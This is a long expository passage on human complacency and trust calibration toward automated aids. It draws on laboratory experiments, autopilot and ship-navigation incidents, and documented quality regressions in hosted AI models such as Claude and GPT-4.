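Both experiments kept the participants' attention on the aid. A user with other work to do may gradually stop checking it, particularly if it has worked well so far. Researchers call this *complacency*, which means monitoring automation too little to catch its failures.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency about automation affects performance. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system was meant to detect malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions it sometimes missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability caught far fewer of the system's failures than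 the others. A second group, who only had to monitor the system, caught nearly all of its failures whether its reliability was constant or varied.

Bailey and Scerbo extended this work in 2007 to systems that failed much less often. As reliability increased, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well, especially when the monitoring was demanding. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

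Checking less can be reasonable. If an aid is wrong once in a thousand outputs, a user who verifies every output does 999 unnecessary checks for each useful one. But the best amount of checking depends on the aid's current reliability, which the user can learn about only by checking.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured how an aid's good record affects how much people check its advice. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an aid proposed a diagnosis, and students could verify it by opening the relevant readings before accepting it. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Half of the students had seen it make one mistake at the start, and the rest had seen no mistakes until then.

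Students who had seen the early mistake opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared with 92.0 per cent among the others. The groups differed more at the end, when nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

Failing to open the readings was only part of the problem, although the numbers are small. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had just looked at. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. Similarly, in the study's first experiment, 11 of the 18 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong. Logs of which screens a user opens would therefore overstate how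 much the user is learning about the aid.

Manzey and colleagues describe the development of complacency as two feedback loops. In the first, correct advice raises trust, so the user checks less carefully, and if nothing bad happens, the user is encouraged to check even less. A failure sets off the opposite loop, which has a much stronger effect. After the single early mistake, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking stayed at its high level even after that. A user whose trust has risen again after a fault may therefore still be checking carefully.

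The experiment did not support the first loop, in which people become more complacent the longer the aid works well. Among students who had never seen a failure, six of 22 followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. The longest sessions lasted two hours, so the experiment does not show what happens over months of use.

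Users whose aid has never visibly failed are the most likely to miss the first errors of a decline. Once they notice one, they should check more carefully and catch later errors more easily. Users of an aid that has always been right 90 per cent of the time saw it fail long ago, and may resemble the more careful half of Manzey's students. But in the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people saw a steadily imperfect system fail repeatedly and still monitored it poorly when they were busy.

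That experiment also suggests another reason a slow decline could be harder to notice than a sudden one, besides the weaker evidence of a problem early on. Participants monitored better when reliability rose and fell every ten minutes. The cluster of errors after a sudden drop may also improve monitoring, but an aid in slow decline looks about as steady from day to day as one that is not declining. The user would then check least carefully when the evidence is weakest. This is an inference, since none of these experiments on complacency included a slow decline.

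### Comparing gradual and sudden declines directly

A direct test would give one group of users a sudden decline and another a gradual decline of the same total size, then compare how soon each group notices. Hutchinson, Yu, Tan, Furuya, Manzey and their colleagues did not run this test. In their experiments, they changed reliability in steps, gave people a new aid for each level, or had the aid fail once or twice. Rittenberg and colleagues' staircase experiment compares falling reliability with rising reliability, rather than sudden with gradual declines.

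*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) did compare gradual and abrupt changes, but in other people's conduct. In its four experiments, people were more likely to accept cheating that developed gradually than cheating that began abruptly. In the first, 76 participants saw pictures of a jar of coins with an estimate of its contents, and approved or rejected the estimate. To approve it, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the true amount.

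Each jar held about \$10. In the abrupt group, the estimates stayed near \$10 for ten rounds and then jumped to \$14. In the gradual group, they rose by 40 cents a round, reaching \$14 in the eleventh. Both groups saw the same estimates of the same jars for the last six rounds, so any difference in their decisions had to come from the earlier rounds.

Gino and Bazerman called the result a slippery-slope effect and attributed it at least partly to people not noticing the change. They suggested that people judge each case against what they have recently accepted, so an estimate of \$12 would look wrong after one of \$10 but not after one of \$11.60.

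The decision to approve an estimate depended on pay as well as on noticing that the estimate was inflated. Approvers received 4 per cent of each estimate they approved, and faced a one-in-ten chance of a check that cost them \$5 if the estimate was too far off. Approving a \$14 estimate earned 56 cents against an average penalty of 50 cents, so a participant who knew it was inflated could still expect to gain about six cents.

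More seriously, the finding itself is now in doubt. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers, Max Bazerman writes that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original results. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had the raw data. According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an article in *The Atlantic*, a Harvard Business School investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers. The 2009 paper was not one of them, and Gino denies wrongdoing. The failed replication is reason enough not to rely on the result.

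Experiments on people's own conduct do not support the general idea of a slippery slope either. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four studies in which participants could engage in severe corruption either immediately or after minor forms of it. Severe corruption was more likely when the opportunity came abruptly. This does not directly contradict Gino and Bazerman's claim, because choosing to act corruptly is different from noticing that someone else has changed, but it does show that an intuitive story about slippery slopes can be wrong.

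Even a solid result about the coin jars would apply only partly to decision aids. The idea of a moving benchmark might carry over, since a clerk who compares the program with how it did last week, rather than when it was new, could miss a long decline in the same way. But participants could see how far each inflated estimate was from the truth, so a careful one could have noticed the problem from one picture. A declining aid's output is either right or wrong, and no single error reveals that errors have become more common. Approvers also had money at stake and had to judge whether to tolerate dishonesty, while a clerk usually has no reason to want a wrong verdict to stand.

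The coin-jar design could be adapted to an automated aid. Suppose one aid's accuracy drops from 90 to 60 per cent at once, while another's falls steadily from 90 to 60 per cent over 100 outputs. By the hundredth output, the first has made about 30 extra errors and the second about 15. If fewer people have noticed the gradual decline by then, the smaller number of errors could fully explain the difference. To test whether people are worse at noticing gradual change itself, researchers would have to compare the groups after equal numbers of extra errors, or compare each group with an ideal detector given the same outputs. They would also need a third group whose aid does not decline, because the phone-screen results show that many reports of failure can come from people whose aid is working as before.

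## Slow failures in autopilots, ship navigation and AI services

In the laboratory, researchers know when an aid changed and can compare each person's estimate of its reliability with the true figure. Evidence from cockpits, ships and online services consists mostly of response times, logs and complaints. Researchers can use these to work out how long a fault went undetected, but they can learn much less about trust, because a person can miss a fault in a machine they distrust, or notice one and wait before acting. In these cases, a fault can also begin suddenly while its effects take minutes or days to build up.

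### Fast and slow autopilot faults

Beringer and Harris (1997) ran two experiments in a small-aircraft simulator, described in *Automation in General Aviation*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They told pilots that the study concerned routine autopilot use, then introduced four faults during a flight, at least 13 minutes apart. The second experiment had 24 pilots, some of whom had encountered different faults in the first experiment nine months earlier.

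| Fault in the second experiment | Speed of the fault | Response timed | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway roll servo, the motor that banks the aircraft | 12–15 degrees a second | First response | 1.1–4.9 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Faulty pitch sensor, which lets the nose drop | 0.2 degrees a second | First response | 0.3–73.7 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| Attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level | Slow drift to a false bank of 25–30 degrees | First diagnosis | 12.7–263 seconds | 34.8 seconds |

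The contrast between 1 to 5 seconds for the roll servo and 13 to 263 for the attitude indicator overstates the effect of speed, because the first range covers any response and the second covers diagnosis. Pilots with the drifting indicator brought the wings back to level after a median of about 22 seconds, before most of them knew what was wrong. The pitch sensor gives a fairer comparison with the servo, and its median response was about four times as long. (The pilot who responded after 0.3 seconds, when the nose had moved less than a tenth of a degree, was presumably reacting to something else.)

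The first experiment, with 29 pilots, included three faults that moved the aircraft at different speeds. Among pilots who switched the autopilot off at once, the average delay was 5.9 seconds for a roll of 6 degrees a second, 11.7 for a roll of 1 degree a second and 17.7 for a pitch change of 0.2 degrees a second. At those rates, an uncorrected aircraft would have moved about 35, 12 and 3.5 degrees by then. Pilots took longer to correct slower faults, but the aircraft had moved less by the time they acted, although a degree of pitch and a degree of bank are not equally dangerous.

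The drifting attitude indicator was an exception to this pattern. It led to an average maximum bank of 48 degrees, compared with 38 for the much faster servo fault. The autopilot was following the faulty indicator, so it banked the aircraft to keep the false reading level. Pilots would normally use this same indicator to check the autopilot.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In another fault in the second experiment, the trim, which holds the nose at a steady angle, moved steadily towards nose-down. The autopilot's pitch control counteracted the trim at first, so the aircraft flew almost normally until the trim became too strong. Thirteen of the 24 flights ended in a dangerous descent near the ground or at excessive speed. The median time to a first action was only about six seconds, but switching the autopilot off did not cure the fault, and pilots took a median of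 16 seconds to pull the circuit breaker that did. Many of these flights therefore ended dangerously even though the pilot had noticed that something was wrong. The real autopilot on which the simulation was based switches itself off when this fault occurs.

Some pilots in the first experiment deliberately overpowered the autopilot by hand while they worked out the problem, and took much longer to switch it off than those who disconnected it at once. A long response time therefore does not show that a pilot trusted the autopilot too much. Pilots who had experienced an autopilot failure more recently tended to respond faster, which might be due to lower trust or to practice.

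### When the autopilot simply stops acting

An autopilot can suddenly stop controlling the aircraft altogether, but the aircraft may fly much as before until wind or a needed correction exposes the failure. *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968) compared these dead failures with faults that steered the aircraft slowly off its path, at a quarter of a degree a second. Eighteen airline pilots flew 702 landing approaches in a Boeing 707-720B simulator, with the faults starting between 450 and 50 feet above the ground.

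*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, reports that pilots missed 39 of 216 dead failures but only 5 of 216 slow drifts. Without a caution light, pilots took an average of 15.7 seconds to respond to a dead failure and 7.2 seconds to a drift. The slow drift was easier to detect because it began to move the aircraft immediately.

Excessive trust is not a very convincing explanation for the misses. Vreuls and colleagues note that pilots must have realised very early that failures would occur on every approach, and were constantly looking for them. The aircraft also had so little height left that, in some of the misses, it may have landed before the pilot noticed anything.

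Controlling more of the system by hand does not always help people detect faults. In experiments by Kessel and Wickens, which Gawron reviews, people tracking a moving target detected faults faster when they controlled the system themselves. But Vreuls and colleagues found that pilots were worse at detecting faults when they flew one axis of the aircraft by hand than when they monitored a fully automatic approach. William Rouse proposed that manual control helps if it gives the operator useful cues and leaves enough attention to notice them.

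### A model of the human monitor

Gai and Curry (1976), in *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks*, offered a way to calculate how long a watchful person needs to detect different faults. Their model has two stages. The observer first uses past readings to predict the next one, by a method called a Kalman filter, which weighs new readings against what is already known about the process. The observer then adds up the differences between actual and predicted readings, and declares a failure when the total passes a threshold. If $y_t$ is the reading and $\hat y_t$ the prediction, the total is

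$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(y_i-\hat y_i)$$

This resembles the CUSUM detector, except that the observer is watching a continuous reading rather than right and wrong answers.

Suppose the threshold is 20 units of accumulated error, with no chance variation and no effect of the fault on the predictions. A step fault that shifts every reading by 2 units reaches the threshold after 10 readings. A ramp fault that grows by 0.1 units per reading takes about 20 readings, and has also grown to 2 units by then. A ramp a quarter as steep takes about 40 readings, and has grown to only 1 unit. Slower faults therefore take longer to detect, but the delay only doubles when the ramp is a quarter as steep, and the accumulated error at detection is about 20 units in every case.

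In practice the predictions may change too, because the observer bases them partly on the faulty readings. A slow fault can then look like a real change in the process, which reduces the differences between predictions and readings and delays detection further.

*Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty* (Gai, 1975), the doctoral thesis behind the model, found that the model predicted people's performance well on simple processes and fitted the data from simulated automatic landings. *Failure Detection by Pilots During Automatic Landing* (Gai and Curry, 1977) later reported the landing experiment, in which pilots detected larger instrument errors faster. Only two pilots took part, so the experiment is weak evidence about pilots in general.

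The model also shows why detection time is a poor measure of trust. A trusting operator might take longer to detect a fault because they demand more evidence, which raises the threshold, or because they look at the instrument less often. A sceptical operator could take just as long if the fault is small and noisy.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At noon on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston, with an autopilot that steered by satellite position from a GPS receiver. On the evening of 10 June it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about \$7 million. The official US accident report, NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), reconstructs how the error grew. (The NTSB is the National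 Transportation Safety Board.)

About an hour after departure, the cable from the GPS antenna came loose. The satellite signal failed at 12:52, returned briefly, and failed for good shortly before 13:12. The receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates position from the last known location and the ship's heading and speed, but could not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The position error grew by an average of only about half a mile an hour. The ship grounded at 22:25 the next day, about 33 hours after the final signal loss, although the NTSB puts the undetected period at more than 34 hours.

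Several checks could have exposed it:

| Check | What it could have shown | Why it did not work |
|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver's own signals | Loss of the satellite position on the first afternoon | The receiver stood in the chart room, chirped for one second and showed only small letters |
| Autopilot's position alarm | A difference of more than 200 metres between the GPS position and the autopilot's estimate | Both now relied on the same compass and speed log, so they agreed |
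| Hourly positions on the chart | The ship leaving its planned track | Officers plotted the positions that the GPS receiver gave them |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | A growing difference from the GPS position | Officers did not deliberately compare the two, the NTSB concluded |
| Buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | The ship was not at the entrance | Another buoy probably appeared on radar where the chief officer expected this one, and he did not confirm it by eye |
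| Depth alarm | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | It was still at zero, its usual setting in harbour |
| Lookouts | Unexpected lights, then blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged their reports but took no action |

The alarm and the hourly plots both depended on the GPS receiver, so neither was an independent check on the GPS position, though they might have looked like two separate confirmations of it. Repeating these checks more often would not have exposed the error.

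The slow growth of the error can explain only why the crew missed it at first. The navigator said that near Bermuda the two positioning systems normally differed by half a mile to a mile, so a comparison in the first hour or two might have looked normal. By 17:00 the next day, a steady drift would have put their readings about 14 miles apart. The chief officer testified that he compared them then and an hour later, and found a difference of about a mile. But the NTSB found no sign that Loran-C had malfunctioned, and concluded that no one was deliberately cross-checking. In the final hours, the missing buoy and the lookouts' reports were also clear signs of a problem.

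The officers may have learned from earlier faults to expect the wrong signs. When the satellite signal had failed before, the radar map usually jumped about and the position alarm sounded. This time the map moved smoothly and the alarm stayed silent. The NTSB suggests that the officers had come to rely on the alarm, which was only a backup, instead of the receiver's own display.

The NTSB names overreliance on automation as one of the probable causes. The strongest evidence for this comes from the last watch, when the second officer told the master that he had seen the next buoy, although he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", so he was using the automated position to dismiss evidence against it. For the previous day, the record shows mainly that nobody noticed the change. The NTSB says the officers may have thought a second source unnecessary because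 the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. Long reliability can reduce checking, but no one measured the officers' trust before or during the voyage. We also cannot tell from an accident report how often other crews noticed a similar fault in time.

### Faults in hosted AI models

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can change it without the user installing anything. The user may notice only that the answers seem worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2025, describes three faults that had degraded answers from its model Claude.

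The first fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending some requests for a version called Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. The routing was "sticky", so someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too.

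In the company's overall figures, this fault would have looked like a small decline that later grew. Users whose requests kept going to the wrong servers experienced a sudden drop, while many others saw no change.

Such a fault is hard to find in an average. Suppose a normal request fails 10 per cent of the time and an affected one 30 per cent. If the fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests, the overall failure rate rises by 0.16 percentage points. A tester would need to check about 140,000 random requests for this rise to be twice the standard error, the typical chance error in the measurement. If the fault affects 16 per cent of requests, about 350 checks are enough. By the same rough rule, a user who always got the wrong server would need only about nine, but could not tell that the server was the cause.

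Two more faults began in late August. One inserted odd characters or broken code into answers, and the other made the system choose lower-quality responses too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The three faults affected different versions of Claude at different times, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic said that early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that it began investigating in late August, when they became more frequent and persistent. Its tests did not detect the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

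### Claude Code in spring 2026

A similar problem arose in 2026 with Claude Code, a tool that uses Claude to write and edit software. In April, the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced two months of complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude spent less effort on each task by default | 4 March to 7 April | Users reported that it seemed less intelligent |
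| A bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices |
| A new instruction limited the length of its text | 16 to 20 April | It wrote worse code |

Anthropic had announced the first change inside the product and expected a slight loss of quality in exchange for faster answers. The other two losses were unintended, and its tests missed both before release. The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff trying to reproduce it. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The length limit passed several weeks of testing, but broader tests later showed a 3 per cent drop.

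A drop of that size is easy to miss. If Claude normally solves 80 per cent of 500 test problems, and the two runs are independent, chance gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Using the same problems both times reduces this variation somewhat, but a narrow test can still miss a loss that affects only certain kinds of work.

All three changes were sudden, but they came at different times and affected different groups of users. Anthropic says together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Its API was unaffected, so a developer who tested the model there would have found no decline and might have concluded that the complaints were mistaken.

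Users' reports eventually led the company to the faults, and it gave particular credit to people who posted specific, reproducible examples. But some users may not have detected the decline, since LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that users assumed the problem was their own. A programmer who blames a bad answer on a poorly worded request may notice every error and still not lower their estimate of the tool's reliability.

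LeadDev also describes a loss of trust in Anthropic over its silence, which is different from a loss of trust in the tool. A user can be angry about a late explanation and still expect good code, or accept the explanation and go back to checking every line. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open, and told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the causes and released fixes.

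### Complaints about an unchanged model

Users can also believe a model has become worse when it has not. In July 2023, after many complaints about GPT-4, OpenAI's Peter Welinder denied that the company had made it less capable. He suggested that people who use a model more heavily start to notice faults they had missed.

That month, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, but every number tested was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Much of the apparent drop was therefore a change in the model's default guess. In a revised study that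 included both kinds of number, Chen and colleagues measured accuracy of 84 per cent for the March version and 51 per cent for the June version.

In their test of computer code, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The code itself was not necessarily worse, but a company whose software ran each answer without removing the marks would have found GPT-4 less reliable for its own purpose. The study showed that a hosted model's behaviour could change considerably within three months, but it was poor evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable overall.

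Chance alone can produce many sincere complaints that a model has become worse. Suppose 10,000 people each give a model 20 tasks, and its failure rate stays at 10 per cent. About 430 of them will see five or more failures, when the average is two. Some will reasonably suspect a decline, especially if their earlier tasks went well. Laboratory participants made the same mistake when they reported failures in a phone-screen aid whose reliability had not changed.

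If the failure rate rises to 12 per cent, about 830 people will see five or more failures, nearly twice as many as before. Each person's experience is still weak evidence of a change, but a provider can learn something from a rise in complaints even when it cannot tell which ones are justified. The number of complaints is an imperfect measure of reliability, though, because publicity can encourage people to report errors they would previously have ignored.

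Real faults and mistaken complaints can also occur close together. Anthropic fixed the bug in Claude Code on 10 April 2026 and introduced the length limit on 16 April. Between those dates, none of the three known problems affected people using the latest version. If a user reported that week that the tool was still getting worse, no one could tell from the complaint alone whether the user was reacting to chance, to the previous month's errors, or to an undiscovered fault.

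## Rising and falling reliability compared

Once engineers repair an aid, it is more reliable than its users think. Under the delta rule with a single learning rate, a rise in reliability from 60 to 90 per cent produces the same average gaps between estimated and actual reliability as a fall from 90 to 60, with the sign reversed. Researchers have long suspected that real users lose trust faster than they gain it. In an experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada, one group's trust in an aid fell even though the aid's reliability improved from 50 to 100 per cent.

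### Six steps up and six steps down

Benjamin Rittenberg and colleagues published the experiment in 2024. Participants played an analyst who classified soil samples by colour. On each trial, an aid recommended "blue" or "orange", and then an image of blue and orange squares appeared for 1.2 seconds. One colour outnumbered the other by only 51 to 49, so the task was hard by eye. The recommendation stayed on the screen while participants chose their answer. They never learned whether their answer or the recommendation was right.

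After 25 practice trials without the aid, participants completed 300 trials in six blocks of 50. The aid's reliability fell by ten percentage points per block, from 100 to 50 per cent, for 45 people, and rose from 50 to 100 per cent in the same steps for another 53. Every ten trials, participants rated their trust in the aid and their confidence in their own ability, both from 0 to 100. In a second experiment, 49 other people used an aid that started at 70 per cent, reached 100 in the fourth block and stayed there.

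| Reliability in each block | Trust | Accuracy of participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50% | Rose slightly at first, then fell | Fell |
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100% | Fell steadily | Rose |
| 70, 80, 90, 100, 100, 100% | Rose for four blocks, then levelled off | Fluctuated between 80 and 85% |

Trust in the first group fell only after a delay, which fits the idea that a slow decline in reliability leaves trust too high for some time. But no group experienced a sudden decline for comparison, and there is no correct trust rating against which to measure how far the group's ratings were off.

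Accuracy followed the aid's reliability in the first two groups, even though trust followed it in only one of them. Rittenberg and colleagues infer that people in the 50 per cent group used the recommendations on at least some trials, perhaps when they were unsure. In the 70 per cent group, trust followed reliability but accuracy did not. During the 150 trials with a perfect aid, when their trust was highest, these participants were only 80 to 85 per cent accurate. They could be wrong only by overruling the aid, so they must have rejected correct advice on 15 to 20 per cent of trials.

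### How a perfect aid can look mediocre

Without feedback, participants could judge the aid only by how often its recommendation matched what they thought they had seen. Suppose a person working alone is right with probability $s$, and the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's. The two then agree on a fraction

$$A = rs + (1-r)(1-s)$$

of the trials, where $r$ is the aid's reliability. If $s$ is 65 per cent, the person agrees with a 50 per cent aid half the time and with a perfect aid 65 per cent of the time. The aid has gone from useless to perfect, but agreement has risen by only 15 points. Someone who mistook agreement for reliability would think that the perfect aid was wrong on a third of the trials.

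For a person who is right 80 per cent of the time alone, agreement rises by 30 points instead. This may help explain why Rittenberg and colleagues also found that trust followed reliability more closely when people were more confident in their own ability. Confidence is not the same as skill, but people who doubt their own judgement have little reason to blame the aid when they disagree with it.

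Weak evidence can explain why trust did not rise, but not why it fell. People in the 50 per cent group may have started with far too much trust in an aid that was no better than chance, then lowered their trust during the session. In the first block, they trusted their aid more than the 70 per cent group trusted its more reliable aid. The researchers had recruited the 70 per cent group separately, and its members were about 25 years old on average, compared with 21 in the other groups. Trust may therefore have fallen in the 50 per cent group and risen in the 70 per cent group partly because it started too high in the first and too low in the second.

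The starting level of 50 per cent is also a problem because, with only two colours to choose from, an aid that is right half the time provides no information. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a poor start from that of a worthless one. Participants also had more warning than most users get. The instructions explained that local conditions could affect the aid's accuracy, and before each block participants read that they were moving to a new location. They therefore knew when reliability might change, but not in which direction.

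A later experiment suggests that the lack of feedback may not be the full explanation. Participants in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* did get feedback, and the aid's initial reliability affected their trust, but their trust still did not follow later changes in reliability. Their accuracy did follow those changes, more strongly when reliability was falling.

When the aid in the ship experiments improved from 55 to 95 per cent reliability, the students' estimates of its reliability rose. The Dalhousie participants, however, were rating trust. Some of the asymmetry may therefore lie in people's trust rather than in their estimates of reliability, since a person can see that an aid has improved and still not want to depend on it.

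### Other aids that improved

In 2001, Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang had people diagnose system failures using only the information from an automated aid. Halfway through, the aid's reliability rose from 60 to 80 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 80 per cent for another, while a third group's aid stayed at 80 per cent. Users noticed the changes in both directions, although their estimates and behaviour did not match the true figures exactly. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites the experiment as evidence that people often underestimate imperfect aids, possibly because they expect automation to be flawless and react strongly when it isn't. Because users had no other source of information, they had to keep paying attention to the aid even when it was poor, which may be why they noticed it improving.

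Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, also tested both directions. Their aid was right 80, 85, 90 and 95 per cent of the time in successive blocks, or in the reverse order. How well people's trust was calibrated had little to do with how well they performed or detected failures. However, Rittenberg and colleagues point out that the paper does not report trust separately for rising and falling reliability, so it cannot show whether trust differed between them.

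*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) reports an experiment in which a much larger improvement did not win experts' trust. Participants reviewed 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each named by a simulated classifier that was right about 19 and wrong about 21. Everyone saw the same photographs, but some saw all the correct names first and others saw all the wrong ones first. For the second group, reliability in effect jumped from zero to 100 per cent after the twenty-first photograph.

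About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology at university. Among these experts, 28 saw the correct names first, and 21 of them said their trust had started high and then fallen. Another 27 saw the errors first, and only eight of them said their trust had risen. Eleven said they did not trust the system at all and five said their trust had fallen, even though the system had just been right 19 times in a row. One expert noticed that accuracy "got much better towards the end" but no longer trusted the system, because its early mistakes had been "too scandalous".

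That remark suggests a reason for lasting distrust other than the number of errors. An expert who sees a butterfly given an absurd name may conclude that the classifier does not understand butterflies, and that later correct answers are luck or easy cases. The photographs included both easy and hard cases. The experts were not told that anything had changed, so they could also reasonably treat the 40 answers as the record of one mediocre system, which is what the answers were meant to represent. An expert who did so would have judged the overall accuracy correctly but misjudged the last 19 answers.

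### Errors that move trust more than successes

The usual explanation for the asymmetry is that an error lowers trust more than a success raises it. Yang and colleagues measured this in their picture-recognition task, where participants first answered alone, then saw the aid's advice, gave a final answer and rated their trust from 0 to 100.

| Participant's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
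|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

An error lowered trust roughly three times as much as a success raised it. Bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led people to abandon a correct answer, but by 3.7 when they ignored it. Good advice raised trust most when it led people to correct a mistake, and least when they already had the right answer. An aid that improves mainly on cases its users can already handle would therefore gain less trust than one that improves on cases they find hard.

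Errors are also more surprising than successes, so these figures do not prove that people weigh errors more heavily. Trust averaged about 71 across the three groups at the end of the session. If a person at that level follows the ordinary delta rule, treating trust as a probability, with a single learning rate of 0.055, an error lowers trust by 3.9 points and a success raises it by 1.6, close to what Yang and colleagues measured. But the rule also predicts that a success will raise trust more than twice as much in the 70 per cent group, where final trust was 57, as in the 90 per cent group, where it was 82. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes, although with only about 25 people per group they could have missed one.

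To see what a true difference in weight would do, give the delta rule a learning rate $\alpha_+$ for successes and a higher rate $\alpha_-$ for errors. A success raises the estimate by $\alpha_+(1-\hat r)$, and an error lowers it by $\alpha_-\hat r$. The estimate stops moving, on average, when the rises and falls balance:

$$r\,\alpha_+(1-\hat r) = (1-r)\,\alpha_-\,\hat r$$

Solving for the estimate gives

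$$\hat r = \frac{r\,\alpha_+}{r\,\alpha_+ + (1-r)\,\alpha_-}$$

With learning rates of 0.05 for successes and 0.15 for errors, a user's estimate of a 90 per cent reliable aid settles around $0.045/(0.045+0.015)$, or 75 per cent, so the user never learns the true figure, however long the experience. Each output closes, on average, 6 per cent of the remaining gap between the estimate and that level. This share, which sets the speed of learning, is the denominator of the fraction.

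| True reliability | Where the estimate settles | Share of the gap closed per output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 60% | 33% | 9% |
| 70% | 44% | 8% |
| 80% | 57% | 7% |
| 90% | 75% | 6% |
| 100% | 100% | 5% |

The user learns faster about an unreliable aid because it makes more errors, and the user's learning rate is higher for errors than for correct outputs. After reliability falls suddenly from 90 to 60 per cent, the user's estimate gets halfway to its new level in about seven outputs. After a rise from 60 to 90 per cent, it takes about 11. A slow improvement also raises the estimate unevenly. Going from 50 to 60 per cent raises it by only eight points, while going from 90 to 100 per cent raises it by 25, so the early stages of an improvement are the easiest to miss.

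Even so, unequal rates cannot explain the most striking results. For the rising staircase at Dalhousie with full feedback, the rule predicts an estimate of about 25 per cent by the end of the first block and 98 per cent by the end of the last. For an expert who saw the classifier's 21 errors first, it predicts about 2 per cent after the errors and 63 per cent after the 19 correct names. A user who learns this way is too pessimistic about any imperfect aid and slow to recognise an improvement, but does eventually recognise it. Trust can stay low or fall after an improvement only if people do not see the successes or do not count them as evidence.

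### Disuse that hides an improvement

People who stop using an aid often stop seeing how well it does. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, analysed the general problem, which they called the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. Because people repeat what has worked and avoid what has not, they learn a lot about options that did well early and little about those that did badly. As a result, they do not find out when an option did badly at first only because of bad luck.

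This can happen without any bias in learning. Suppose the insurance clerk, who judges 75 per cent of claims correctly without the program, weighs its successes and errors equally but learns about it only by using it. If the clerk's estimate of its reliability is too high, the clerk keeps using the program, sees more errors than expected and lowers the estimate. If the estimate is too low, the clerk works by hand and sees nothing that could raise it. When engineers repair the scanner and the program's reliability returns to 90 per cent, a clerk who has stopped using the program still has the estimate from the last day of use.

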